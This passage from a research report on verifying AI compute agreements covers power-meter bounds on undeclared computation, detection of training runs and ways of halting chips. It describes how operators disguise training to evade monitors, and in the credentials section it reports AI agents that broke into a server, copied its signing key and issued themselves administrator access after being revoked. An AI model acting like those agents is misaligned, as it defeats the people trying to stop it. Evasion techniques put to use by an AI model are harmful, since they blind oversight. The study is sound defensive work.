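where P is the power in watts, r is the energy per operation in joules, F is the number of operations per second, and P₀ is the overhead, which covers cooling, idle circuits and everything else apart from the arithmetic. The meter shows only P.

If the meter reads 300 watts and overhead accounts for 80, the other 220 watts could power 100 trillion operations per second at 2.19 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) each, or 200 trillion at 1.10 pJ. Both rates fit the reading equally well, and measuring for longer averages out the meter's random errors but doesn't show which rate is correct.

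The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, where the chip keeps the data, and the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects of the first three by running the same matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, in 60 combinations of them. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation, a 24.8-fold spread. Most of the spread came from the number format, with energy use differing 13.5-fold between 8-bit integers and 32-bit numbers. The data changed energy use by a factor of 1.88. Moving the data to more distant memory added only 4 per cent, though this would probably matter more in work that spends most of its time fetching data.

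The energy an operation uses depends on its data, because circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1. Varied numbers cause much more switching than a stream of zeros. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes the same explanation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of this effect. In one test, an A100 drew 67 per cent more power with random numbers than with fixed ones and ran 4 per cent slower, so it used about 1.7 times the energy per operation. The review also cites changes in power of nearly 40 per cent from *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, by Gregersen, Patel and Choukse.

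The number format still affects power draw on newer chips. In small tests on a Blackwell GPU, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 17 watts for 4-bit arithmetic and 46 watts for 8-bit.

### Two ceilings on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. Without the second assumption, an operator could declare work it never did and use the energy for something else.

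Over a period of time, the total energy is

E = r_d × C_d + r_u × C_u + E₀,

where C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energy costs, and E₀ is the overhead. The verifier knows E and C_d, but it knows the costs and the overhead only within a range. It can raise an alarm only if the reading exceeds the most that an honest run might use, with declared operations at their highest cost and overhead at its highest level.

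The verifier is worst off when the declared work is actually cheap and the overhead low, because the reading then has the most room to rise before it looks suspicious. Dividing that spare energy by the lowest possible cost of an undeclared operation gives a ceiling:

C_u ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_u,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest costs of a declared operation, and ΔE₀ is the width of the overhead range.

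It is easier to compare cases if both amounts of work are shares of the GPU's capacity, meaning the most operations it could perform in the declared format over the same period. If h is the declared share, the energy ceiling becomes

s × h + b, with s = (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_u and b = ΔP₀ ÷ (r_u × F_max),

where ΔP₀ is the overhead range in watts and F_max is the GPU's peak speed in the declared format.

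Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for undeclared work. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, the time ceiling is γ × (1 − h). The bound is the lower of the energy and time ceilings. More declared work can mask more undeclared work in the energy reading but leaves less time for it, so the worst case is where the two ceilings are equal.

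### The result for an A100

In the main case, the declared work uses 16-bit arithmetic, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can confirm this. Declared operations then use between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ each. The least energy-intensive undeclared operations, on 8-bit integers, use 0.51 pJ each.

The idle GPU drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Allowing for a 5 per cent meter error widens this to a range of 41.2 watts. The A100's peak speed is 312 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. This gives

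s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14,

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10^−12 × 312 × 10^12) = 0.26.

The ceilings meet when 2.14h + 0.26 = 2 × (1 − h), where h is the share of the GPU's capacity that the operator declares. This gives h = 0.42 and a bound of 1.16, so when the operator declares 42 per cent, the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

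| Declared share of capacity | Energy ceiling (machines) | Time ceiling (machines) | Undeclared work the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is close to the 40 per cent utilisation that earlier sections assumed for a large training run. But a real run at 40 per cent doesn't leave the chip free for the other 60 per cent of the time, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. A verifier that knew how long the declared work should take could therefore lower the time ceiling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes using external sensors to account for computation, lists unusually slow declared work as one sign of undeclared use.

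The time ceiling also varies between chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 4-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 8-bit. If 8-bit is also twice as fast as 16-bit, γ rises to 4, and the worst case would be 1.56 machines with the A100's other figures unchanged. The ceiling can also depend on which 8-bit format is used. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) found that 8-bit integers and floating-point numbers have the same peak speed on NVIDIA's H200 and B200, but that integers are about 30 times slower on the B300.

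### What the tests demonstrated

The figure of 1.16 combines the least favourable value of every unknown, and a real chip may never reach them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues used another A100 to compare honest runs with runs that included undeclared work. With 10, 15 and 21.6 per cent of capacity declared, undeclared work of 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 machines respectively stayed below the alarm level. The formula allows 0.72 machines in the last case. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 machines.

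The result of 0.41 was a narrow one. The most energy-hungry repeat came within 1 per cent of the alarm level.

The worst case of 1.16 machines doesn't show that anyone could secretly train a model on that scale, and it probably overstates how much an operator would gain from cheating. The undeclared operations in these tests used about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues separately measured parts of a language model, converted to 8-bit integers and processing real text, and found that those operations used at least 2.53 pJ each. Using that figure in the formula instead of 0.51 lowers the worst case to about 0.40 machines. Other useful work may use less energy per operation, so 0.40 is not a guaranteed limit.

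### Would a better meter help?

Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the GPU's own energy counter. NVIDIA doesn't publish the counter's accuracy for the A100, so they assumed an error of up to 5 per cent.

That is in line with the best independent test of NVIDIA's power sensors. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) examined more than 70 GPUs and checked the sensors on some of them against an external meter. NVIDIA claimed an accuracy of 5 watts, but the error was usually within about 5 per cent of the reading, or up to 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700. The error varied from card to card, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer.

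Timing causes further errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor averages power over only 25 milliseconds of every 100 and misses the rest. When Yang and colleagues ran a load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error reached 30 per cent. Inserting short delays to shift the load's timing reduced the standard deviation to below 5 per cent. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's readings update only about ten times a second, too slowly to follow short calculations.

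Other sensors are more accurate. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) found that power calculated from the on-chip energy counters of AMD accelerators matched readings from separate sensors in the machine under a steady load. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a laboratory meter, connected to a server with four H100s, that has an error of 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of its measuring range.

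At 0.51 pJ per operation, each unexplained watt could power about 2 trillion operations per second, or 0.6 per cent of an A100's capacity. A sensor that reads 5 per cent too low on a GPU drawing 300 watts would miss 15 watts, which could power undeclared work equal to 9 per cent of that capacity.

Even so, better sensors would barely lower the worst-case bound. Removing the 5 per cent allowance narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 33.3 watts, but lowers the bound only from 1.16 to 1.13 machines. Most of the uncertainty is in how much energy each operation uses, which even a perfect meter can't measure. The better reason to install an external meter is that the operator can't tamper with it through the chip's software.

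### What further checks could add

A verifier could narrow the range by learning more about the work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the effect of several additions, each combined with those above it in the table.

| What the verifier adds | Worst case (machines) | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic | 1.16 | A separate check of the declared work |
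| Re-running the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 | Knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can observe today |
| Assuming that undeclared work resembles the language-model calculations they measured | 0.071 | The clock speed, and an assumption about what the operator wants to do |
| Ruling out the overhead of a cold, empty GPU | 0.059 | All of the above, and a GPU that is busy throughout |

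Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it uses on the verifier's own hardware. The verifier then has to allow only for the difference between that hardware and the hardware being checked, rather than for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which gives the bound of 0.34. The A100s they compared differed by 2 to 3 per cent, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, their value for chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

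How much undeclared computing a meter can rule out depends on the chip's clock speed. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that an operator could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 by adjusting the clock speed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) states that re-running declared work sharply tightens the bound on undeclared computing, but this holds only if the verifier accounts for the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the bound stays close to one machine.

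Three methods might establish a chip's clock speed: tamper-proof reports from the chip, a rule that fixes the speed across the facility, or an antenna that picks up the clock's radio emissions. None is ready for use, so the bounds of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 are not achievable today.

Re-running the work is also difficult. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware, because of how chips round numbers and the order in which they add them. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the operator lied. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem when a model is answering requests. A verifier that knows details such as the chip type and the exact weights can reproduce the outputs on identical hardware or by imitating the chip's rounding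 in software.

The verifier needs to check only a random sample. If an operator has misreported 1 per cent of a large set of records, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Even a perfect match doesn't reveal the clock speed, since a chip gives the same answer when it runs more slowly.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an unverified assumption about the operator. The lower figure uses the 2.53 pJ measured on the language model in place of the 0.51 pJ needed to multiply zeros. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses that much energy, and an operator hiding work that uses less could exceed this bound.

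The last step excludes readings from a GPU that had not yet loaded any work, which narrows the overhead range to 31.3 watts. Overhead still accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining bound. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted sensor, the worst case would fall to 0.030 machines.

An operator secretly training a frontier model would probably use 16-bit arithmetic for the undeclared work too. Under this assumption, each undeclared operation uses more energy, 0.76 pJ, and has no speed advantage. The bound is then 0.66 machines, or 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. The assumption is weaker for newer chips, on which shorter number formats have become common.

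### From one GPU to a data centre

All these measurements come from one GPU model, with one version of NVIDIA's driver, on one cluster. The cluster's settings also prevented Kimpson and colleagues from fixing the clock speed, and the speed stayed within about 3 per cent during the main measurements. An operator that controls the clock could widen the range of energy use beyond what they measured. Widening it by their estimated factor of 1.5 would raise the worst case from 1.16 to roughly 1.4 machines.

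Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a bound for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them and which formats to use, and the paper leaves open how to account for that choice. Multiplying the result for one GPU by the number of chips therefore gives only a rough estimate. On that basis, if 0.41 machines of undeclared work could go unnoticed on every chip, about 3,000 A100s could perform 10^24 undeclared operations in 30 days. The strictest proposals would prohibit training at that level. At 0.059 machines, it would take about 21,000 chips.

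A facility's meter also measures the power used by much more than GPUs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) puts the GPUs' share of an AI cluster's power at 41 per cent, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for a whole facility. If the power used by everything else changed by 5 per cent without explanation, the change would equal 7 per cent of the GPUs' power. Metering individual servers would avoid some of this uncertainty, but the verifier would have to install and protect many more meters.

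### What this means for a trip threshold

An honest operator faces little of this ambiguity because it knows its own chips, number formats and clock speeds. In the A100 tests, energy use rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of operations when the type of work stayed the same, so a threshold in joules can serve as a limit on operations. But if the operator moved a job from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, it could perform about 13 times as many operations before reaching the old threshold.

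When an operator may be cheating, the verifier has to allow for every honest explanation of the meter reading. Suppose the operator declares 42 per cent of an A100's capacity for one hour. An honest run could use anything from 0.20 to 0.39 kilowatt-hours, depending on the data and the overhead. The shutdown threshold therefore has to be at least 0.39, because a lower one could halt an honest run. At that threshold, up to 0.18 kilowatt-hours, after rounding, is left for undeclared work, which is enough for the 1.16 machines in the worst case.

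The verifier could instead ignore the declaration and set the total energy cap as if every permitted operation were of the type that uses the least energy, which is 0.51 pJ per operation on an A100. But a correctly declared 16-bit job uses 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, so it would trip the safeguard after only a quarter to a half of its permitted operations. Few operators would accept such a limit unless the permitted number were far above what they needed.

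An energy threshold is still useful against crude cheating. If the operator declares a GPU idle, the meter limits undeclared work to 0.26 machines, so a chip running at full power would soon trip the safeguard. If the verifier has correctly measured the range of energy use under honest operation, a reading above that range is good grounds for a halt, because the declared work can't account for the extra energy. A reading below the threshold is much weaker evidence that the operator has kept to its declaration.

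## Can a power meter tell that a training run is under way?

A power meter can probably detect a training run if the run is large and its chips work in step. Total electricity use reveals little about what the chips computed, but training makes power rise and fall in a regular rhythm that ordinary inference lacks, and a fast meter can detect that rhythm. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Later studies report some, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real AI data centre with an uncooperative operator.

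### The rhythm of a training run

A large training run divides its data among many chips. In each iteration, every chip processes its share and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then exchange these results, update the model in the same way and start the next iteration together. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating. Because they all switch between the two at about the same time, the whole facility's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

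*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80 per cent when it pauses to communicate. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models a facility whose power drops by about 30 per cent in a cycle of roughly one second. Real cycles range from one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, which contained a training cycle of 0.40 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), or one every 2.5 seconds, that at first looked like a stability problem on the grid.

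When a model is answering requests (inference), its power use fluctuates without repeating at any one rate, because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software adds and removes them at every step. A power spectrum shows the difference from training most clearly. It separates the meter's readings into cycles of different frequencies and measures the strength of each. A training run with one iteration per second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, while the fluctuations from inference are spread over many frequencies.

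### Following a rhythm that drifts

The peak shifts in frequency because every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of per cent for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the effect on a facility's meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs when their frequency was steady, but only 23 per cent when it typically strayed by 0.4 Hz.

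Their alternative is Viterbi tracking, a method that engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It then picks one frequency per frame, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so that the resulting path has the highest possible score:

V = (total contrast − total movement) ÷ number of frames.

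Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the strength of the chosen frequency and the typical level in its frame. Movement is the distance the path travels between frames, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz. Suppose a run slows down and its peak moves by two steps. Following the peak subtracts 2 points from the score. If the peak is 7.4 times as strong as the typical level, staying on it adds 2 points in every frame, which offsets the move after one frame. With inference, the path can only jump between random fluctuations, and the jumps subtract more points than they add. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

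Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the tracker detected every run whose frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 Hz. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which made up a tenth of the simulated facility's peak computing load, did not interfere with detection.

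The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, the high and low phases of a one-second cycle blended into the same number, and detection fell to 32 per cent. Ordinary billing data are far too infrequent. Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a commercial customer's meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually stores only the energy used in each 15 minutes. A verifier would need a meter that records more often, or a way to get more frequent readings from an existing one.

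The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and had no facility recordings to check it against. The false-alarm rate is therefore less certain than the detection rate. If real inference is more regular than in their model, a threshold that gives 1 per cent false alarms in the simulation could give many more in practice.

### When the operator tries to hide

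Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of the five-minute windows. Only one kind of disguise worked well, and its strongest version hid 73 per cent of windows.

A training run lasts for weeks, however, so the verifier doesn't need to catch every window. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 runs with the strongest disguise, each for 24 hours. By combining the evidence from successive windows, the verifier caught 44 per cent of the runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Another version of the disguise hid 55 per cent of windows, but the verifier caught every run within six hours.

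These disguises don't slow the chips, but they make the model learn less from the same amount of computation. In tests with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the disguise that was harder to detect required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, and the other required 267 per cent more. Adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise lowered the 93 per cent figure only to 81 per cent. If the penalty were the same at full scale, a run of 10^26 operations would become one of 1.9 × 10^26, and the operator would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time under the meter. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for frontier models.

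The 87 per cent figure may also overstate the chance of catching a well-informed operator. It is an average over runs with different rhythms, and nearly all the runs the detector missed would have gone undetected however long the verifier watched. An operator that knew how the detector worked could try to make its own run resemble the missed ones.

### Sensors closer to the chip

A sensor on a single GPU can pick up details that disappear in a facility's total power draw. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models in training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads, for five seconds at a time. A classifier, software that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and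 non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models absent from those examples.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's current when it updated the model's weights. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step. Inference never updates the weights, so it has no such dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

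Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors already inside the chips. They collected nine of the readings that NVIDIA's GPUs report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their data cover about 117 GPU-hours on nine GPU models, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Their classifier for detecting training was right 98.2 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. It also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data.

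The researchers played both attacker and defender over five rounds. In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier from the round before. An updated classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of that round's disguises before it was trained on them, and all of them afterwards. Disguised training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or more, because traffic between the chips left further traces.

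These results depend on genuine power readings, but an operator could fake the readings or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume secure hardware that prevents this. Even a simple outside meter would also help. Using a smart plug on one workstation, they found that some disguises made the CPU work hard, which raised the power used outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The GPU's own readings did not include that increase.

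### Comparing the chip with its declared work

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson's software instead learned only what the declared work looked like, from reference recordings of a GPU that was idle or running inference. It flagged anything that differed, so the verifier did not need to anticipate each disguise.

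Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The detection software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. In continuous monitoring, it raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five successive windows. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Some of these episodes lasted only five seconds.

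The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of around six an hour.

The method also relies heavily on the reference recordings. When the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. That failure is obvious, but a worse one occurs if the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the recordings, because the monitor then treats training as normal. In one test where training made up only about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely and raised no alarm on declared work that might have warned the verifier.

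Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed this fault, because the monitor still caught nearly all such training. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recordings and to test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

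The four designs differ most in where the sensor sits.

| Study | Sensor | Data | Detection of the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the facility's supply | Simulated | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU's supply cables | Real, one GPU | 48–88% of recordings; at least 98% with the extra rule |
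| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU's supply | Real, one GPU | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the GPU | Real, up to eight GPUs | 43% |

The studies used different disguises, so the last column is not a ranking. Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best against the two classifiers. The facility meter would be much easier for a verifier to install and protect than a probe on each of 100,000 GPUs, but it is the only one of the four designs not supported by real data.

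### False alarms and automatic halts

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a facility with no training run under way.

Most alarms would also be false if hidden training were rare. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains hidden training, and the detector catches 96 per cent of these windows but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 windows, it would correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

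Combining windows can greatly reduce false alarms. If the verifier acts only when at least three of the 12 windows in an hour raise an alarm, and false alarms in different windows are independent, it would wrongly act against an innocent facility in 0.02 per cent of hours, or about once every 200 days. An undisguised run, caught in 96 per cent of windows, would still meet this threshold in practically every hour.

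Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible rule that lets the verifier stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For each window, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√*p*). They multiply these factors together and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary window with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7, so a single odd window soon loses its effect. If two successive windows both score above all 5,000 innocent windows in the comparison set, each gives a factor of about 35, which is enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule caused three false alarms.

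Both calculations assume that false alarms are independent, which may not be true in real buildings. Parshall added power recordings of real training jobs to recordings from the grid, with thresholds meant to allow about one false alarm a day. Most tests came reasonably close to that rate, but a few had 7 to 13 times as many false alarms because the background changed from week to week. A textbook method that assumes a constant background did far worse. At one site, it should have given about 0.1 false alarms in 120 hours, but between 37 and 110 of those hours contained a false alarm. If a machine in the building pulses at a similar rate to training for days, combining windows will make the verifier more confident in a false detection.

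False alarms also increase with the number of sensors. Parshall wanted to find small undeclared clusters anywhere on the American grid, which has about 200,000 local supply lines. One false alarm a day on each line would add up to six million a month. Probes on individual GPUs have the same problem. At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm.

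Three alarms a day may be tolerable if each only prompts an inspector to look at the records. But if each one halts the facility, an honest company that serves a model to the public will have three outages a day. An alarm from a single window is therefore a poor trigger for a halt, though it could prompt a check with another sensor. Training is slow enough to allow time to gather stronger evidence. In a 29-day run, like the H100 example in an earlier section, a day's delay lets the operator complete only about 3 per cent more of the computation.

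### Other loads with the same rhythm

Even a correct detection shows only that something in the facility is running on a schedule like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model, including an ordinary program with a regular loop, a power controller, and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three detection rules classified each of the five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. One of the five performed every step of training and then discarded the result. Its power use was identical to that of real training, so no analysis of the meter's readings could have distinguished the two.

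Some of these loads occur in practice. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's power management. They expect this to matter less in a large cluster, where the chips' controllers aren't synchronized. Large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, may also repeat regularly. A verifier could measure each facility's harmless cycles beforehand and ignore those frequencies, but an operator that knew which frequencies were ignored could run its training at one of them.

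Most proposals for a cap would allow small training runs, which also produce a rhythm in power use. To tell whether a run exceeds the cap, the verifier therefore also has to estimate how much computation it uses, and electricity use gives only a loose bound on that amount.

### Training without a visible rhythm

Some training has a rhythm slower than the range the tracker searches. The jobs in Parshall's tests, recorded on 8 or 16 GPUs, took 10 to 16 seconds per iteration, or 0.06 to 0.10 Hz, but Kimpson and colleagues searched only down to 0.3 Hz. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames.

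In asynchronous training, the chips don't all wait for one another, which weakens the shared rhythm in their power use. Kimpson and colleagues did not design their tracker for this. In one simulated example, their three detection rules caught between 47 and 100 per cent of such runs. A related method, DiLoCo, divides a run among groups of chips that exchange updates only occasionally. The chips within each group still work in step, so each group should have its own rhythm, but Parshall found no published power measurements of such a run.

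The rhythm can also fade or disappear for innocent reasons. Large power swings cause problems for the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them out. NVIDIA's GB200 generation of chips has built-in smoothing that keeps power from falling too far between bursts of calculation. Parshall calculates that a smaller rhythm would remain, but nobody has tested whether a detector could find it. EasyRider instead uses hardware in each rack to turn a sudden drop in the power drawn from the grid into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

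If separate equipment does the smoothing, the verifier can place its meter between that equipment and the chips, where the rhythm remains. This doesn't work for smoothing built into the chips. The verifier would have to know what smoothing a facility uses before it could treat a steady reading as evidence that nobody was training a model there.

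## What can carry out the halt?

An operator can already stop its own computers by ending a job, cancelling an account or cutting the power. Someone who wants to stop them against the operator's will has far fewer options, because the chips that would make this possible exist only as designs and simulations. The table lists the methods in order, from software to the whole building.

| Means | What triggers it | Speed after the trigger | What else it stops | Who controls it | Status |
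|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler or gateway | A usage limit or a command | At once, or up to about five minutes where the tally updates slowly | Usually nothing | Operator | In use |
| Cancelled credentials or cloud account | An alert or a command | When a system next checks the credential | Other work using the same credential or account | Whoever issued it | In use |
| Power cap or slower clock | A preset limit or a command | Usually under a second | Slows everything on the chip | Operator | In use |
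| Throttling circuit | A signed command or a detector on the chip | Microseconds | Slows some other work | Undecided | Simulated |
| Licensed chip | An allowance running out | At once, but possibly days after a regulator stops renewing licences | Everything on the chip | Regulator or manufacturer | Proposed |
| Disconnecting the building | A fault, a command or an order | A fraction of a second, unless backup power takes over | Everything in the building | Operator, sometimes the utility | In use |

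### Ending jobs and cancelling credentials

Software is the most selective way to halt an AI system, since a scheduler can kill one job and leave the others running. According to Axios, a person can use Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent needs to reach other systems.

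Cancelling credentials helps when staff can't quickly find every running copy of an agent, because a copy without access can do much less outside its own machine. But only the party that issued a credential can cancel it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used access keys belonging to Hugging Face's own users, which OpenAI couldn't cancel. OpenAI found some of these keys on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

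Cancelling a credential also achieves little if an agent can make another. On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials for its package server and took the server offline. By 13 July, agents had broken into the rebuilt server and copied its signing key, the secret it used to mark credentials as genuine. They could then issue themselves administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key and the code for using it among files left on the server, and did the same. Halting the first group would not have prevented this, because the files would still have been there.

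A cloud company can go further and suspend a customer's account, which stops all of that customer's work on the company's machines. Ansari describes this as common practice. Suspension has limited reach, though, because the customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own computers.

### Slowing the chip

Power caps and clock limits are already built into AI chips, but they slow almost everything the chip does. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University looked for controls that would slow a language model more than other programs. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 and tested ten ways of restricting its memory system.

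A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill repeatedly uses data held in the chip's shared cache, a small and fast memory, whereas decode often waits for data to arrive. The researchers chose four controls that suit these different bottlenecks. The table shows the effect of cutting each resource to one eighth or, for the delay, making it eight times as long. It also shows how much hardware each control needs, measured in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

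| Control | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 clock cycles |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles |

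The added circuits are tiny compared with a chip of tens of billions of transistors. They are also fast. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz, 5,000 cycles take 3.5 microseconds and 80,000 take 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds for the longer time, apparently an arithmetic error. Shrinking the cache takes longest because old data in the disabled part remain usable until the program replaces them.

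A chip would need at least two of these controls, because the most effective one for each phase barely affects the other phase. The effects of combined controls usually overlap, because they restrict the same bottleneck. If two controls each halve the speed, most pairs leave the chip running at more than a quarter of its original speed. One exception is combining a smaller cache with slower main memory. The smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so each restriction makes the other worse.

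Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models. The controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the targeted phase, except for one calculation that depends heavily on the cores' own memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

The study covers inference only. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so it may respond similarly, but nobody has simulated that. Even an 80 per cent cut in speed would not end a training run. The 29-day run in the earlier H100 example would take 145 days, or less if the operator added chips.

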